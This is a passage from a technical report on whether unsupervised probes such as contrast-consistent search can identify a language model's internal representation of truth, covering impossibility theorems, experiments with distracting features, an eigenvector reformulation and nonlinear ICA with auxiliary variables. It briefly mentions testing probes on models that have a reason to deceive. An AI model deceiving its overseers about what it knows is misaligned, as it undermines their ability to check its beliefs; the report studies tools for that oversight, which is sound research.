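- The averaged probability of "Yes" changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, which reverses the answer.

(The published proof overlooks questions for which p̃ is exactly one half, where the answer would not change.)

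In the worked example of CCS, the pair had p⁺ = 0.818 and p⁻ = 0.269, which gave a loss of 0.041 and the answer "Yes". The replacement changes these probabilities to 0.182 and 0.731. The loss is still 0.041, but the averaged probability of "Yes" falls from 0.77 to 0.23. The original, asymmetric confidence term would change from 0.072 to 0.033, which is why this theorem needs the symmetric version. Theorem 1 holds for both versions.

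Reversing the sign of the weights changes every answer at once, whereas under Theorem 2 each answer can change separately. Most of the training sets that Burns and colleagues used contained 600 examples. For 600 questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. If any probe attains a given loss, then for each of these sets there is a probe that gives those answers and attains the same loss.

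Like Locatello and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues start from a solution and change its meaning without changing the quantity available for judging it. That quantity is the whole distribution of the observations in the first proof, but only one loss function in the second. A method that used the activations differently could still distinguish between probes with the same loss, so the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues do not prove that truth is unidentifiable from activations.

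The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues need much weaker assumptions. Yes and no don't have to be equally likely, the correct answers don't have to be independent of anything, and g can have any relation to them or none. Any h is the exclusive or of the correct answer and a function k that marks the questions h gets wrong. The coin-toss argument requires k to depend only on factors other than truth, but these theorems allow any k.

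In a forum post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that if CCS works, it does so because of inductive biases, including the choice of prompt, the optimiser and the kind of probe. Its success would be an empirical fact and would not follow from the logic of the loss.

### Can a linear probe express an arbitrary feature?

A defender of CCS can reply that these probes are only theoretical. CCS uses a linear probe, and a weighted sum of activations is unlikely to count the letters in a question. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not show that the probes are expressible or that training would find them. In their post, they add that the burden of proof should fall on defenders of CCS, since nobody has shown that linear probes should find knowledge without also finding many other things.

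A linear probe needs more than a direction for h to find h. Let A be 1 if a text ends in "No" and 0 if it ends in "Yes". The probe in Theorem 1 outputs h on the "Yes" text and 1 − h on the "No" text, which is h xor A. A probe that output h on both texts would have a consistency term of 1, the largest possible. Truth has the same form as h xor A. If c is 1 when the correct answer is "Yes" and 0 when it is "No", a text is true exactly when c xor A is 1.

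The model must therefore encode h xor A along its own direction, because directions for h and A are not enough. If the four combinations of h and A lie at the corners of a square, h xor A is 1 at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates those two from the others. The best line classifies three corners correctly, for 75% accuracy. Normalisation doesn't remove h xor A, because it subtracts only the average of each group, and h xor A varies within both groups.

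The kind of contrast pair determines which of these features the loss can reject. If the two halves are a claim and its negation, the truth of the un-negated claim is the same for both, so that feature fails the consistency test. If the halves are instead one statement followed by "True" or "False", the rival feature reverses whenever the truth of the text does, so it passes.

Some exclusive ors are obviously useful for a model to compute. For example, if a text reports somebody's opinion and ends with an answer, whether the two match is an exclusive or of two words. The use is less obvious when one of the words is an arbitrary addition to a question. When Farquhar and colleagues reported that CCS had found such a word, Sam Marks doubted in the comments that this was possible. Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the paper, replied that language models encode such combinations linearly. He suggested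 that this is useful because any yes-or-no function of a and b can be read linearly from a layer that has directions for a, b and a xor b.

Marks tested the claim in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. The data were statements about city locations and their negations, half preceded by "Alice:" and the rest by "Bob:". Marks trained linear probes on activations from the language model LLaMA-2-13B to predict whether the name was Alice, whether the statement contained "not", and the exclusive or of the two, for which the model has no apparent use. The probe for the exclusive or was perfectly or almost perfectly accurate on statements left out of training.

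Marks then subtracted the average activation of each group, negated and un-negated, from the statements in that group, much as CCS does with its two groups. This removed the direction for "not", but a probe could still recover the exclusive or. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe reached at most 75% accuracy. The shuffled network had the same architecture, so the encoding seems to come from training.

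The same data also contain the example of truth (T) and negation (F). Linear probes could read both T and T xor F, so a linear probe trained on this model could find either. Marks also found that a probe trained with labels on un-negated statements transferred less well to negated ones. We would expect this if the probe had mixed T and T xor F. The two are identical on un-negated statements, where F is always 0, so labels on those statements cannot separate them.

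Other evidence is weaker. One commenter tried to replicate the result on a different model, with product reviews, and reached over 90% on each of the two features but at most 75% on their exclusive or. A linear classifier can reach 75% without a separate direction for the exclusive or, though the commenter had low confidence in the result. In Marks's data, the exclusive or of "Alice" and "not" accounted for much less variation than either feature alone. This makes CCS less likely to find it, because the confidence term in CCS favours directions along which activations vary a lot.

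Restricting the probe to linear functions therefore rules out many of the features that Theorem 1 allows, but some features other than truth remain. Which ones remain depends on the model, the layer and the prompt.

### Few pairs in many dimensions

With too few contrast pairs, a linear probe can also fit features that the model does not encode. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and each activation has 4,096 numbers. To make the probe's answers match an arbitrary h, we need weights w for which w·a⁺ = s and w·a⁻ = −s in every pair, with s positive where h is 1 and negative where h is 0. That gives 2,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, so such weights generally exist.

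After normalisation, the activations in each group add up to zero. If they have no other linear dependence, the equations have a solution for any h that uses both answers, as long as we choose the sizes of the values of s so that those values also add up to zero. Scaling up all the values of s brings the loss as close to zero as we like. So almost every one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer the questions has a linear probe with nearly perfect loss.

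This is a shortage of data rather than a failure of identifiability. With 100,000 pairs there would be 200,000 equations for the same 4,096 weights, and an arbitrary h would almost never satisfy them. Researchers can detect the problem without labels by computing the loss on pairs held out from training. A probe that has memorised its answers would not generally give consistent and confident outputs on new pairs. A probe for an exclusive or that the model encodes would pass this check, as would a probe for truth.

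The discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* shows how small samples can distort results. Marks trained on 80% of two sets of 1,500 statements each, which gave 2,400 training statements for 5,120 dimensions. Accuracy on those statements would have meant very little, so Marks reported accuracy on the remaining 20%.

A reader noticed that some of the accuracies were well below 50%, which should not happen on independent test data. Marks traced this to how a small, balanced dataset splits into training and test parts. If statements about India happen to be mostly true in the training part, they must be mostly false in the test part, so a probe that learns the pattern does worse than chance. Marks reran the probes on 10,000 inputs as a check. The distortion lowers test accuracy, so it can't explain the high scores for exclusive ors.

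### Does more logic help?

CCS uses only the logic of negation. Burns and colleagues suggest adding further consistency constraints. The most obvious candidate is the rule for conjunction, that "p and q" is true exactly when both p and q are true.

Such rules exclude many answers. For example, a set of statements might contain ten logically independent propositions (the truth of some never determines the truth of another), their ten negations, and the 45 statements that join two of the propositions with "and". Without any rules, there are 2⁶⁵ ways to label these 65 statements as true or false. The rule for negation reduces this to 2⁵⁵, and the rule for conjunction reduces it further to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

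Further rules of logic do not reduce the number below 1,024, because each way of assigning truth values to the ten propositions determines the value of every compound statement, and the result obeys all the laws of logic. In general, n independent propositions have 2ⁿ consistent truth assignments. Each describes a way the world could be, and logic does not determine which one is correct.

Conjunctions fix the overall sign, as Burns and colleagues point out. Suppose p is true and q is false, so that "p and q" is false. If we reverse all three labels, p becomes false while "p and q" becomes true, which is impossible. But we can change the value of p alone and recompute every compound statement that contains it without breaking any rule of logic.

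When propositions depend on each other, fewer assignments of true and false are consistent. For example, the ten claims that a tower is taller than 100 metres, 200 metres and so on up to 1,000 have 1,024 possible assignments. Each claim implies all the earlier ones, so only 11 of these are consistent, one for each range of heights. Finding the correct one still requires measuring the tower.

A linear probe can return only the consistent assignments that the model encodes along some direction. More logical constraints would therefore be enough if the model's own view were the only consistent assignment encoded this way. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it is, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Mistaken beliefs can satisfy the same laws of logic as correct ones. In their post,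 they give a 70% probability that unsupervised methods based on consistency will not be directly helpful for alignment, and over 95% that CCS itself will not be.

Stricter logical rules could even count against the truth variable. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that any model has fully coherent probabilities, since even approximating them is computationally very hard. If they are right, the model's own probabilities break some of the rules, and a simpler variable that broke fewer would have a lower loss.

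Canavan and colleagues did not test richer consistency rules. The disagreement depends on how many consistent features a model encodes. Burns and colleagues expect few, in which case a researcher could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, but acknowledge having no solid empirical evidence for this.

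## What do unsupervised methods find when they are run anyway?

Training always returns some solution, even when the data do not determine a unique one. That solution may still be right if the method's inductive biases happen to suit the data. Researchers have tested this on image models and truth probes, using data whose correct answers they knew but withheld from the method.

### Image models

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues ran six leading disentanglement methods on images with known factors. Each method was a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty whose strength the researcher had to choose. The team trained every method at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, and repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates.

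They graded the models with six disentanglement scores, all of which require the true factors or a way to generate new images from them. One score, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information about a factor the most informative coordinate carries than the second most informative one. The gap is large only if a single coordinate carries most of the representation's information about that factor.

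The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in a model's scores, averaged over data sets and types of score. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, so two runs that differed only in their seed could score very differently. A lucky run at a poor setting often beat an unlucky run at a good one. These proportions varied widely between data sets. For one score, method and penalty strength together explained 4% of the variance on images of cars and 93% on images of shapes set against patches of Munch's *The Scream*.

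Variation between runs would matter less if a researcher could pick out the good ones without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried several quantities that can be computed without knowing the factors, including how accurately a model reconstructs its images. None of them tracked the disentanglement scores consistently. They also tried choosing the method and strength that had done best in one setting and using them in another, and counted how often the result at least matched a randomly chosen model:

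| Where the chosen setting was reused | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same score, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% |

The last two rows apply to someone with a new, unlabelled data set, for whom the borrowed setting is little better than a random choice. Even with a good setting, they still have to choose a seed.

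These experiments do not directly confirm the impossibility theorem, because the theorem concerns continuous factors and, as Locatello and colleagues note, their data sets have a small number of discrete ones. Most of the images were also synthetic. The longer 2020 version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, added photographs of a real robot arm, which brought the total to over 14,000 models. It reached the same conclusion about choosing models without labels.

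### The original results for CCS

The case for CCS began with better numbers. Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten data sets, covering tasks such as classifying reviews, identifying topics and answering questions about a passage. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets. The other five models gave these average accuracies:

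| Method | Uses labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | No | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, with answers balanced 50/50 | No | 67.2% |
| Top principal component | No | 70.1% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% |

CCS was 4 points more accurate than the models' own balanced answers, and its accuracy varied about half as much between differently worded prompts. It was 12.5 points less accurate than a probe trained with labels. Its accuracy ranged from 61.7% for GPT-J to 82.1% for UnifiedQA, and for RoBERTa it did worse than the balanced answers.

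Labels did enter the evaluation in one place. The CCS loss does not determine which group of answers is "Yes", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the higher accuracy. On 400 test questions, the usual number, this would raise the average accuracy of random guessing from 50% to about 52%.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's balanced answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS may have recovered knowledge that the output no longer reflected, but its gain depended on where they took the activations. In the decoder, the part of the model that writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather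 than the false content.

The row for the top principal component matters most for identifiability. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies the most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences a⁺ − a⁻ within each contrast pair, and classified each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. PCA has no term for consistent probabilities, yet it achieved 2.9 of the 4 points that CCS gained over the balanced answers. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is salient, meaning that it is easy to find because it accounts for much of the variation. The result also suggests that CCS might return the most salient feature, whether or not it is truth.

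### Adding a rival feature

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding other features to the text. They used three of the data sets from the original study and three language models: T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla-70B. They ran CCS, PCA and k-means clustering with 50 seeds each. They reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

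**Random words.** The first experiment used film reviews, with contrast pairs that called each review positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, PCA, k-means and CCS had all classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS runs now sorted the reviews by the added word, with 100% accuracy. The other CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights, did not.

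The added word is the same in both halves of a pair, so a direction for the word alone would cancel out when PCA takes differences. The methods must have used a combination of the word and the answer, the kind of exclusive or that CCS cannot reject. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems had shown that such a rival was possible, and the experiment produced one.

When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still found the correct answers on Chinchilla despite the added words, while CCS sometimes found the answers and sometimes the added words. On T5-11B, the unsupervised methods scored about 50% on this task, even though logistic regression could solve it. The activations therefore contained the answer in linear form, but not prominently enough for the unsupervised methods to find it.

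**An explicit opinion.** Real data sets rarely contain random words, so Farquhar and colleagues next added the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random for each review. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and this time the CCS runs agreed with each other. The problem appeared at every layer they tested.

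One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B. The instruction-tuned model was more resistant, so Farquhar and colleagues used five mentions to show the effect clearly. They acknowledge that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matches the one at the end of the text, rather than represent her opinion. Either way, the probe does not track the sentiment of the review, but only a probe that represents Alice's opinion would show that probes confuse a model's beliefs with those of a character.

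The third experiment avoids this problem by leaving Alice's opinion implicit. The prompt begins with three examples in which Alice identifies the topic of a text. She is right about an album but deliberately wrong about two companies, because she dislikes capitalism. The probe then has to classify a new text without the prompt stating her opinion on it, and half of the new texts are about companies.

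Alice's expected answers are the correct answers, reversed whenever the topic is a company. In the earlier notation, they are T xor k, where T is now the correct answer and k marks the company texts. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS runs gave Alice's answers on the company texts but remained accurate on the others, so they had not simply failed. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers, although a plot of the activations showed separate clusters that would have allowed either classification. The instruction-tuned model gave correct answers throughout.

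CCS had a different problem on T5-11B. With either version of the prompt, it scored about 60% on texts that were not about companies and much higher on those that were. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the probe had mostly learned to recognise companies. They had deliberately made half of the texts about companies, which was enough to create a rival feature even when Alice answered correctly.

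In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt instead of adding a rival feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with three prompts. The plain prompt asked only whether an answer was true or false. The second added instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths, and the third attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was lower with the plain prompt, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models.

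Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for knowledge should not be affected by such instructions. But the instructions might change what the model computes, not just what the probe finds. Burns and colleagues said that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true, and a warning about myths could prompt it to do so. This makes the fourth experiment weaker evidence than the first three. Sensitivity to the prompt is still a practical problem, because without labels a researcher can't tell which prompt gives the most accurate probe.

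**Agreement with PCA.** Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods make independent errors and are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict. They take this as evidence that the consistency term contributes little. However, two methods that both track truth would also agree more often if they tended to err on the same questions, so we can't tell from agreement alone why the methods behave alike.

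### Variance and consistency

Schouten and Bloem looked for the reason in the loss. The confidence term pulls the weights towards directions of high variance because probabilities near 0 or 1 require scores w·a far from zero. When they trained on film reviews with the confidence term alone, the weights had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 to the top principal component (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). With the consistency term alone, the weights had almost no overlap with the leading components.

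The earlier comparison, in which accuracy dropped without the confidence term, used Llama-2-7B and five data sets. The confidence term alone gave between 81% and 100% accuracy on these data sets.

Consistency alone does badly because a probe can satisfy it trivially. Both probabilities stay close to one half along any direction in which the activations barely vary, whatever that direction represents. Schouten and Bloem conclude that a probe's consistency should be judged relative to how much the activations vary.

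Their results also show that the direction of greatest variance can miss the truth feature. They repeated the tests with activations from the full stop after the answer instead of from the answer itself. On statements about city locations, PCA's accuracy fell from 99% to 51%, while CCS stayed at 98% or more. On Amazon product reviews, PCA fell from 94% to 53%, while CCS stayed above 90%. The truth feature had become the second-largest component of the differences, which classified the city statements with 97% accuracy. CCS's consistency term can therefore make a large difference when something other than the intended contrast varies the most. This would not have shown up in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison if the largest component in their data already separated the halves of each pair consistently.

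### CCS as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem turned relative consistency into a problem with an exact solution. Let s⁺ = w·a⁺ and s⁻ = w·a⁻ be the scores of the two halves of a pair. If the halves are true opposites, the scores cancel, so the sum s⁺ + s⁻ varies much less than the scores themselves. For each pair, the comparison is

(s⁺ + s⁻)² − (s⁺)² − (s⁻)² = 2s⁺s⁻

This is most negative when the scores are large and opposite. The method therefore looks for the direction w of length one that maximises

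S(w) = −2 Σ (w·a⁺)(w·a⁻) = wᵀMw

where the sum runs over all pairs and M is the matrix −Σ(a⁺a⁻ᵀ + a⁻a⁺ᵀ). In the earlier worked example, the normalised activations were a⁺ = (0.2, 1.3) and a⁻ = (0.1, −1.1). The direction of the second number gives −2 × 1.3 × (−1.1) = 2.86, while that of the first gives only −0.04.

A direction w is an eigenvector of M if multiplying it by M changes only its length and possibly its sign, so that Mw = λw, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If w has length one, S(w) = λ, and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the highest S of any direction of that length. A computer can find this eigenvector directly, without random starting weights. The other eigenvectors are at right angles to it and correspond to other contrasts in the data, ranked by eigenvalue.

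The table compares this solution with 30 runs of CCS, using activations from the answer at layer 16. The ± figures are standard deviations between seeds:

| Data set | Task | CCS accuracy | Top eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Is a city in a given country? | 99% ± 0 | 99% |
| Amazon | Is a product review positive? | 93% ± 0 | 94% |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 87% ± 0 | 87% |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 71% ± 14 | 82% |
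| COPA | Which cause or effect is more plausible? | 59% ± 6 | 53% |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 54% ± 6 | 50% |

The exact solution matches CCS on datasets where CCS is reliable. On other datasets it removes the variation between seeds but can give a poor answer, as it does on COPA and RTE. The search was therefore not the only cause of the disagreement between CCS runs.

Schouten and Bloem found an explanation in the eigenvalues. On Amazon, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, which suggests that the two halves of each pair differed in one main way. On the data sets where CCS was unreliable, the eigenvalues were closer together, which suggests several competing differences.

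On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the top eigenvector tracked the difference in sentiment between the two answers to a question. For example, one question asks whether the more likely effect of a host serving dinner to his guests is "His guests were gracious" or "His guests went hungry," and the first answer is both more plausible and more pleasant. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. The model had therefore represented the correct answer, but Schouten and Bloem needed the labels to confirm that the second eigenvector tracked it.

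Schouten and Bloem ran a similar analysis and found the features from the earlier example of truth and negation. They took statements about cities, with and without "not", and contrasted all four versions of each. The top eigenvector separated true from false statements. The second separated them by whether the claim was true with any "not" removed, and the third by whether "not" was present. These are T, T xor F and F in the earlier notation, so a linear probe could find either truth or T xor F, as in Marks's tests.

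### When two eigenvalues are equal

Suppose truth and sentiment have directions u and v, which are at right angles and have the same eigenvalue λ. Any direction of length one in the plane that contains them can be written as w = cos θ·u + sin θ·v. Since uᵀv = 0,

S(w) = λ cos² θ + λ sin² θ = λ

S has the same value at every angle θ, so it cannot distinguish truth from sentiment or from any mixture of the two. Linear ICA has the same problem with a round Gaussian cloud, where every rotation fits equally well.

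Eigenvalues in real data are never exactly equal, but nearly equal eigenvalues have almost the same effect. Suppose u and v have eigenvalues of 10 and 2, and chance variation in the sample adds 0.1 to each of the two off-diagonal entries of M. The top eigenvector then turns by less than one degree. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 9.9, the same variation turns it by 32 degrees, and if they are equal, by 45 degrees. A larger sample reduces this variation, which helps unless the eigenvalues are truly equal.

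The CCS loss behaves differently, according to a calculation made for this report. Suppose truth and sentiment each shift the activations by +1 or −1 along their own directions, u and v. All four combinations are equally common, and the two members of each pair have opposite values of both features. If the probe's weights have length 3, every score along either u or v is 3 or −3, and the loss is 0.002. Halfway between u and v, the two features cancel in half of the pairs. The probe gives those pairs a probability of one half, which raises the loss to 0.125.

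The four combinations of truth and sentiment form the corners of a square, and the CCS loss, like linear ICA, can use that shape to find the right axes. This separates truth from sentiment but does not show which axis is truth. The two solutions have equal loss, so the starting weights determine which one a run reaches. This could explain why some of Farquhar and colleagues' CCS runs found one feature and some found another.

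### Success on clean data

On the city statements, all 30 CCS runs were about 99% accurate. The two halves of each pair differ in truth and in little else that the model represents strongly. CCS favours strong contrasts, so on these pairs it finds truth. This is good evidence that Llama-2-7B has a prominent linear representation of whether simple statements are true. The result is also partly due to how the pairs were built, since choosing what differs between two texts is a form of supervision.

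A method's accuracy on clean data is much weaker evidence of what it will find when the data contains a stronger competing feature. When Farquhar and colleagues added Alice's opinion to clean film reviews, the methods switched to detecting her opinion, even though their losses and settings had not changed.

Agreement between runs also doesn't show that a probe has found truth. In the image experiments, researchers could at least tell that something was wrong because the seeds disagreed. When the reviews included Alice's explicit opinion, the CCS runs agreed with each other and were still wrong about the reviews. A large gap between eigenvalues likewise shows only that one contrast dominates, and in those reviews the dominant contrast would presumably be Alice's opinion.

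The best evidence that CCS finds something more general comes from transfer between tasks. When Burns and colleagues trained it only on Amazon reviews, it averaged 71.8% across the data sets, slightly more than when trained on each one separately. A probe that had learned a quirk of product reviews would not transfer this well. But transfer cannot rule out a feature that coincides with the correct answer in all ten data sets, such as the answer that most people would give. Distinguishing such a feature from truth requires questions that most people get wrong but for which the model encodes the right answer, or questions on which the model has a reason to deceive. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on active deception because they knew of no suitable test.

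All the language models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. The instruction-tuned model was harder to distract than the others, so newer models, which usually receive such training, might be too. But CCS still sometimes learned the random words on that model, and repeating Alice's opinion enough times produced the same failure as on the other models.

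## How does an observed auxiliary variable restore identifiability?

The impossibility theorem assumes that every example comes from one distribution. Many data sets also record an auxiliary variable, such as when, where or from whom each example came. If the distribution of the latent factors changes with this variable while the mixing function stays the same, the variable can rule out rival explanations that the examples alone cannot. Each value of the variable defines an environment, a data set with its own distribution of the factors.

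### A rotation in two environments

Suppose two independent Gaussian factors have mean zero. In environment A, both have variance 1. In environment B, the first has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. A rival explanation rotates the factors by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = 0.707(z₁ − z₂) and ẑ₂ = 0.707(z₁ + z₂)

The covariance of the rotated factors is half the difference between the original variances. In environment A it is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian factors with zero covariance are independent, so the rotation can't be detected from environment A alone. In environment B the covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and each rotated factor has a variance of 2.5, so their correlation is 0.6. This rules out the rival explanation, which requires the factors to be independent in both environments.

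Rotating by another angle θ gives a covariance of 1.5 sin 2θ in environment B, which is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Those rotations only reorder the factors and change their signs. Linear ICA could not have separated the factors in either environment alone, because they are Gaussian in both.

The argument assumes that both environments share one mixing function. If the mixing could change, a rival explanation could rotate the factors in A but not in B. The two variances must also change in different proportions. If both had risen to 4, the cloud of points would have grown but stayed round, and no rotation would have been detectable.

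### From time segments to any side variable

In a time series, a simple auxiliary variable is the segment each data point came from. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a long recording into segments and trained a neural network to predict each point's segment. The network is given no time stamps, so it can succeed only by learning how the distribution changes between segments. They proved that applying linear ICA to the learned features recovers the latent factors up to a separate function of each one. In the simplest models that function is a square, so the analyst learns the size of a factor but not its sign.

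Hyvärinen and Morioka presented this as the first rigorous, constructive and very general identifiability result for nonlinear ICA. In a later review, Hyvärinen and colleagues say that a 2014 proof by Sprekeler and colleagues was probably the first to allow general mixing functions. That proof required every factor to have a different pattern of correlation over time, an assumption Hyvärinen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases.

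The proof for time segments uses nothing about time except that the factors' distributions differ between segments. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) therefore replaces the segment number with any observed variable u that changes these distributions. This variable could be the previous observation in a time series, the sound that accompanies an image, or a class label. The review's other examples are the subject in a medical study and the country in an international study.

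Khemakhem and colleagues then applied the idea to the variational autoencoder. Their identifiable version, iVAE, lets the distribution of the factors depend on u. It also allows noise in the observations and fewer factors than observed variables, neither of which the 2019 theorem covers.

### What the theorems assume

Both results assume that the factors are independent once u is known. In terms of log densities,

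log p(z | u) = q₁(z₁, u) + q₂(z₂, u) + ⋯ + qₙ(zₙ, u)

The factors may still be dependent overall. For example, temperature and humidity could be correlated over the year because both are higher in summer, as long as they are independent within each season.

Because of this assumption, an analyst cannot simply compute an auxiliary variable from the data. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner give the example x₁ = z₁ + z₂ with u = x₁. Among observations with u = 3, z₁ always equals 3 − z₂, so fixing u makes the factors dependent. They add that an auxiliary variable computed from x could not work in general, because that would contradict Darmois's construction. By the same reasoning, sorting the observations into clusters and using the cluster number as u generally won't help.

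The mixing function must be smooth, invertible and the same in every environment, but it can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated. For iVAE, different factor values must always produce different observations before the noise is added.

iVAE also assumes that each factor's distribution belongs to an exponential family:

log p(zᵢ | u) = λᵢ₁(u)Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) + ⋯ + λᵢₖ(u)Tᵢₖ(zᵢ) + a term in zᵢ alone + a term in u alone

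The functions T, called sufficient statistics, stay fixed, and only their weights λ change with u. A Gaussian factor with mean m and variance v has two sufficient statistics, z and z², with weights m/v and −1/(2v). Khemakhem and colleagues consider the assumption mild because exponential families can approximate any distribution. But a closer approximation may need more sufficient statistics, and each one increases the number of environments the proof requires.

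The proofs require smooth densities, so they do not cover a truth variable with only two values, but the underlying idea still helps. In the earlier example of truth (T) and negation (F), T xor F could replace T only when exactly half of the statements were true. A second environment with a different share of true statements would therefore rule out the replacement, as long as negation stayed independent of truth.

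Finally, the auxiliary variable u must change the factors' distributions enough, and in sufficiently different ways. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner call this the assumption of variability, and say it is their only assumption that is not weak or natural.

### Why subtracting log densities works

An unrestricted mixing function causes trouble because it can stretch and compress space in any way. Let g be the inverse of the mixing function, so that z = g(x), and let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of g, known as its Jacobian. The density of the observations in environment u satisfies

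log p(x | u) = log p(z | u) + log |det J(x)|

The last term measures how much g stretches volume near x. The analyst does not know it, but it is the same in every environment. Choosing one environment as a baseline, labelled 0, and subtracting its log density gives

log p(x | u) − log p(x | 0) = Σᵢ [qᵢ(zᵢ, u) − qᵢ(zᵢ, 0)]

The Jacobian no longer appears. The analyst can estimate the left side from data, and the right side is a sum of functions, each of a single factor.

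In the example with two environments, the log density in B minus that in A is 0.375z₁² − 0.693. Observations with z₁ = 2 therefore have 2.24 times the density in B that they have in A, and observations with z₁ = 0 have half. An analyst who knows how the variances changed can compute the size of z₁ from this ratio, however complicated the mixing function is.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the rest of the proof for factors with one sufficient statistic each. Suppose two explanations predict the same data in every environment. Their log-density differences must then be equal:

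Σᵢ αᵢ(u) Tᵢ(zᵢ) = Σᵢ α̃ᵢ(u) T̃ᵢ(z̃ᵢ) + a constant for each u

Here αᵢ(u) is the change in factor i's weight from the baseline to environment u, and the tildes mark the rival explanation. Each environment other than the baseline gives one linear equation. With n linearly independent equations, we can solve for the rival's n statistics, each of which is a weighted sum of the true statistics plus a constant. This replaces infinitely many possible nonlinear relationships with an unknown matrix of weights, which linear ICA can often resolve.

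Many later proofs use the same subtraction. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, call the log-density difference an attribute potential and show that it underlies results from nonlinear ICA, iVAE and causal representation learning. They also use it to study unobserved environments. Two explanations that agree in every observed environment can still disagree about a new one. They agree about the new environment if and only if the equations between their log-density differences also hold for it.

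### Counting the environments

If both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian factor can change, each factor contributes two unknowns, z and z². With n factors, solving for all 2n unknowns takes 2n linear equations. Each equation compares another environment with the baseline, so we need 2n + 1 environments, including the baseline.

With two factors, these five environments are enough:

| Environment | Mean and variance of z₁ | Mean and variance of z₂ | Log density minus baseline |
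|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | z₁ − 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 1 | 0.375z₁² − 0.693 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | z₂ − 0.5 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 4 | 0.375z₂² − 0.693 |

Real environments would change several means and variances at once, which is fine as long as the four equations remain linearly independent. Five environments do not guarantee this. If both means and both variances were 1 in environment 4, the last entry would be z₁ + z₂ − 1, which is the sum of the entries for environments 1 and 3. It would add no information, and the variability assumption would fail.

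The equations still leave an unknown matrix, because z̃₁, z̃₁², z̃₂ and z̃₂² may each be a weighted sum of z₁, z₁², z₂ and z₂², plus a constant. For Gaussian factors, a short argument, which is this report's own, removes most of this freedom. If z̃₁ were z₁ + z₂, its square would contain z₁z₂, and if z̃₁ contained z₁², its square would contain z₁⁴. Neither term can appear in a weighted sum of the four statistics, so z̃₁ can only be a single true factor, possibly rescaled and shifted. The general iVAE theorem for two or more sufficient statistics gives a similar result if the statistics and the mixing function are smooth enough.

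The argument fails when only the means change. If every factor has variance 1 in every environment, rotating the factors produces new ones that are also independent with variance 1, but have different means. The rotation therefore can't be detected, however many such environments we observe. To identify the factors up to their order and a separate function of each, Khemakhem and colleagues therefore exclude families in which, roughly, only the mean changes.

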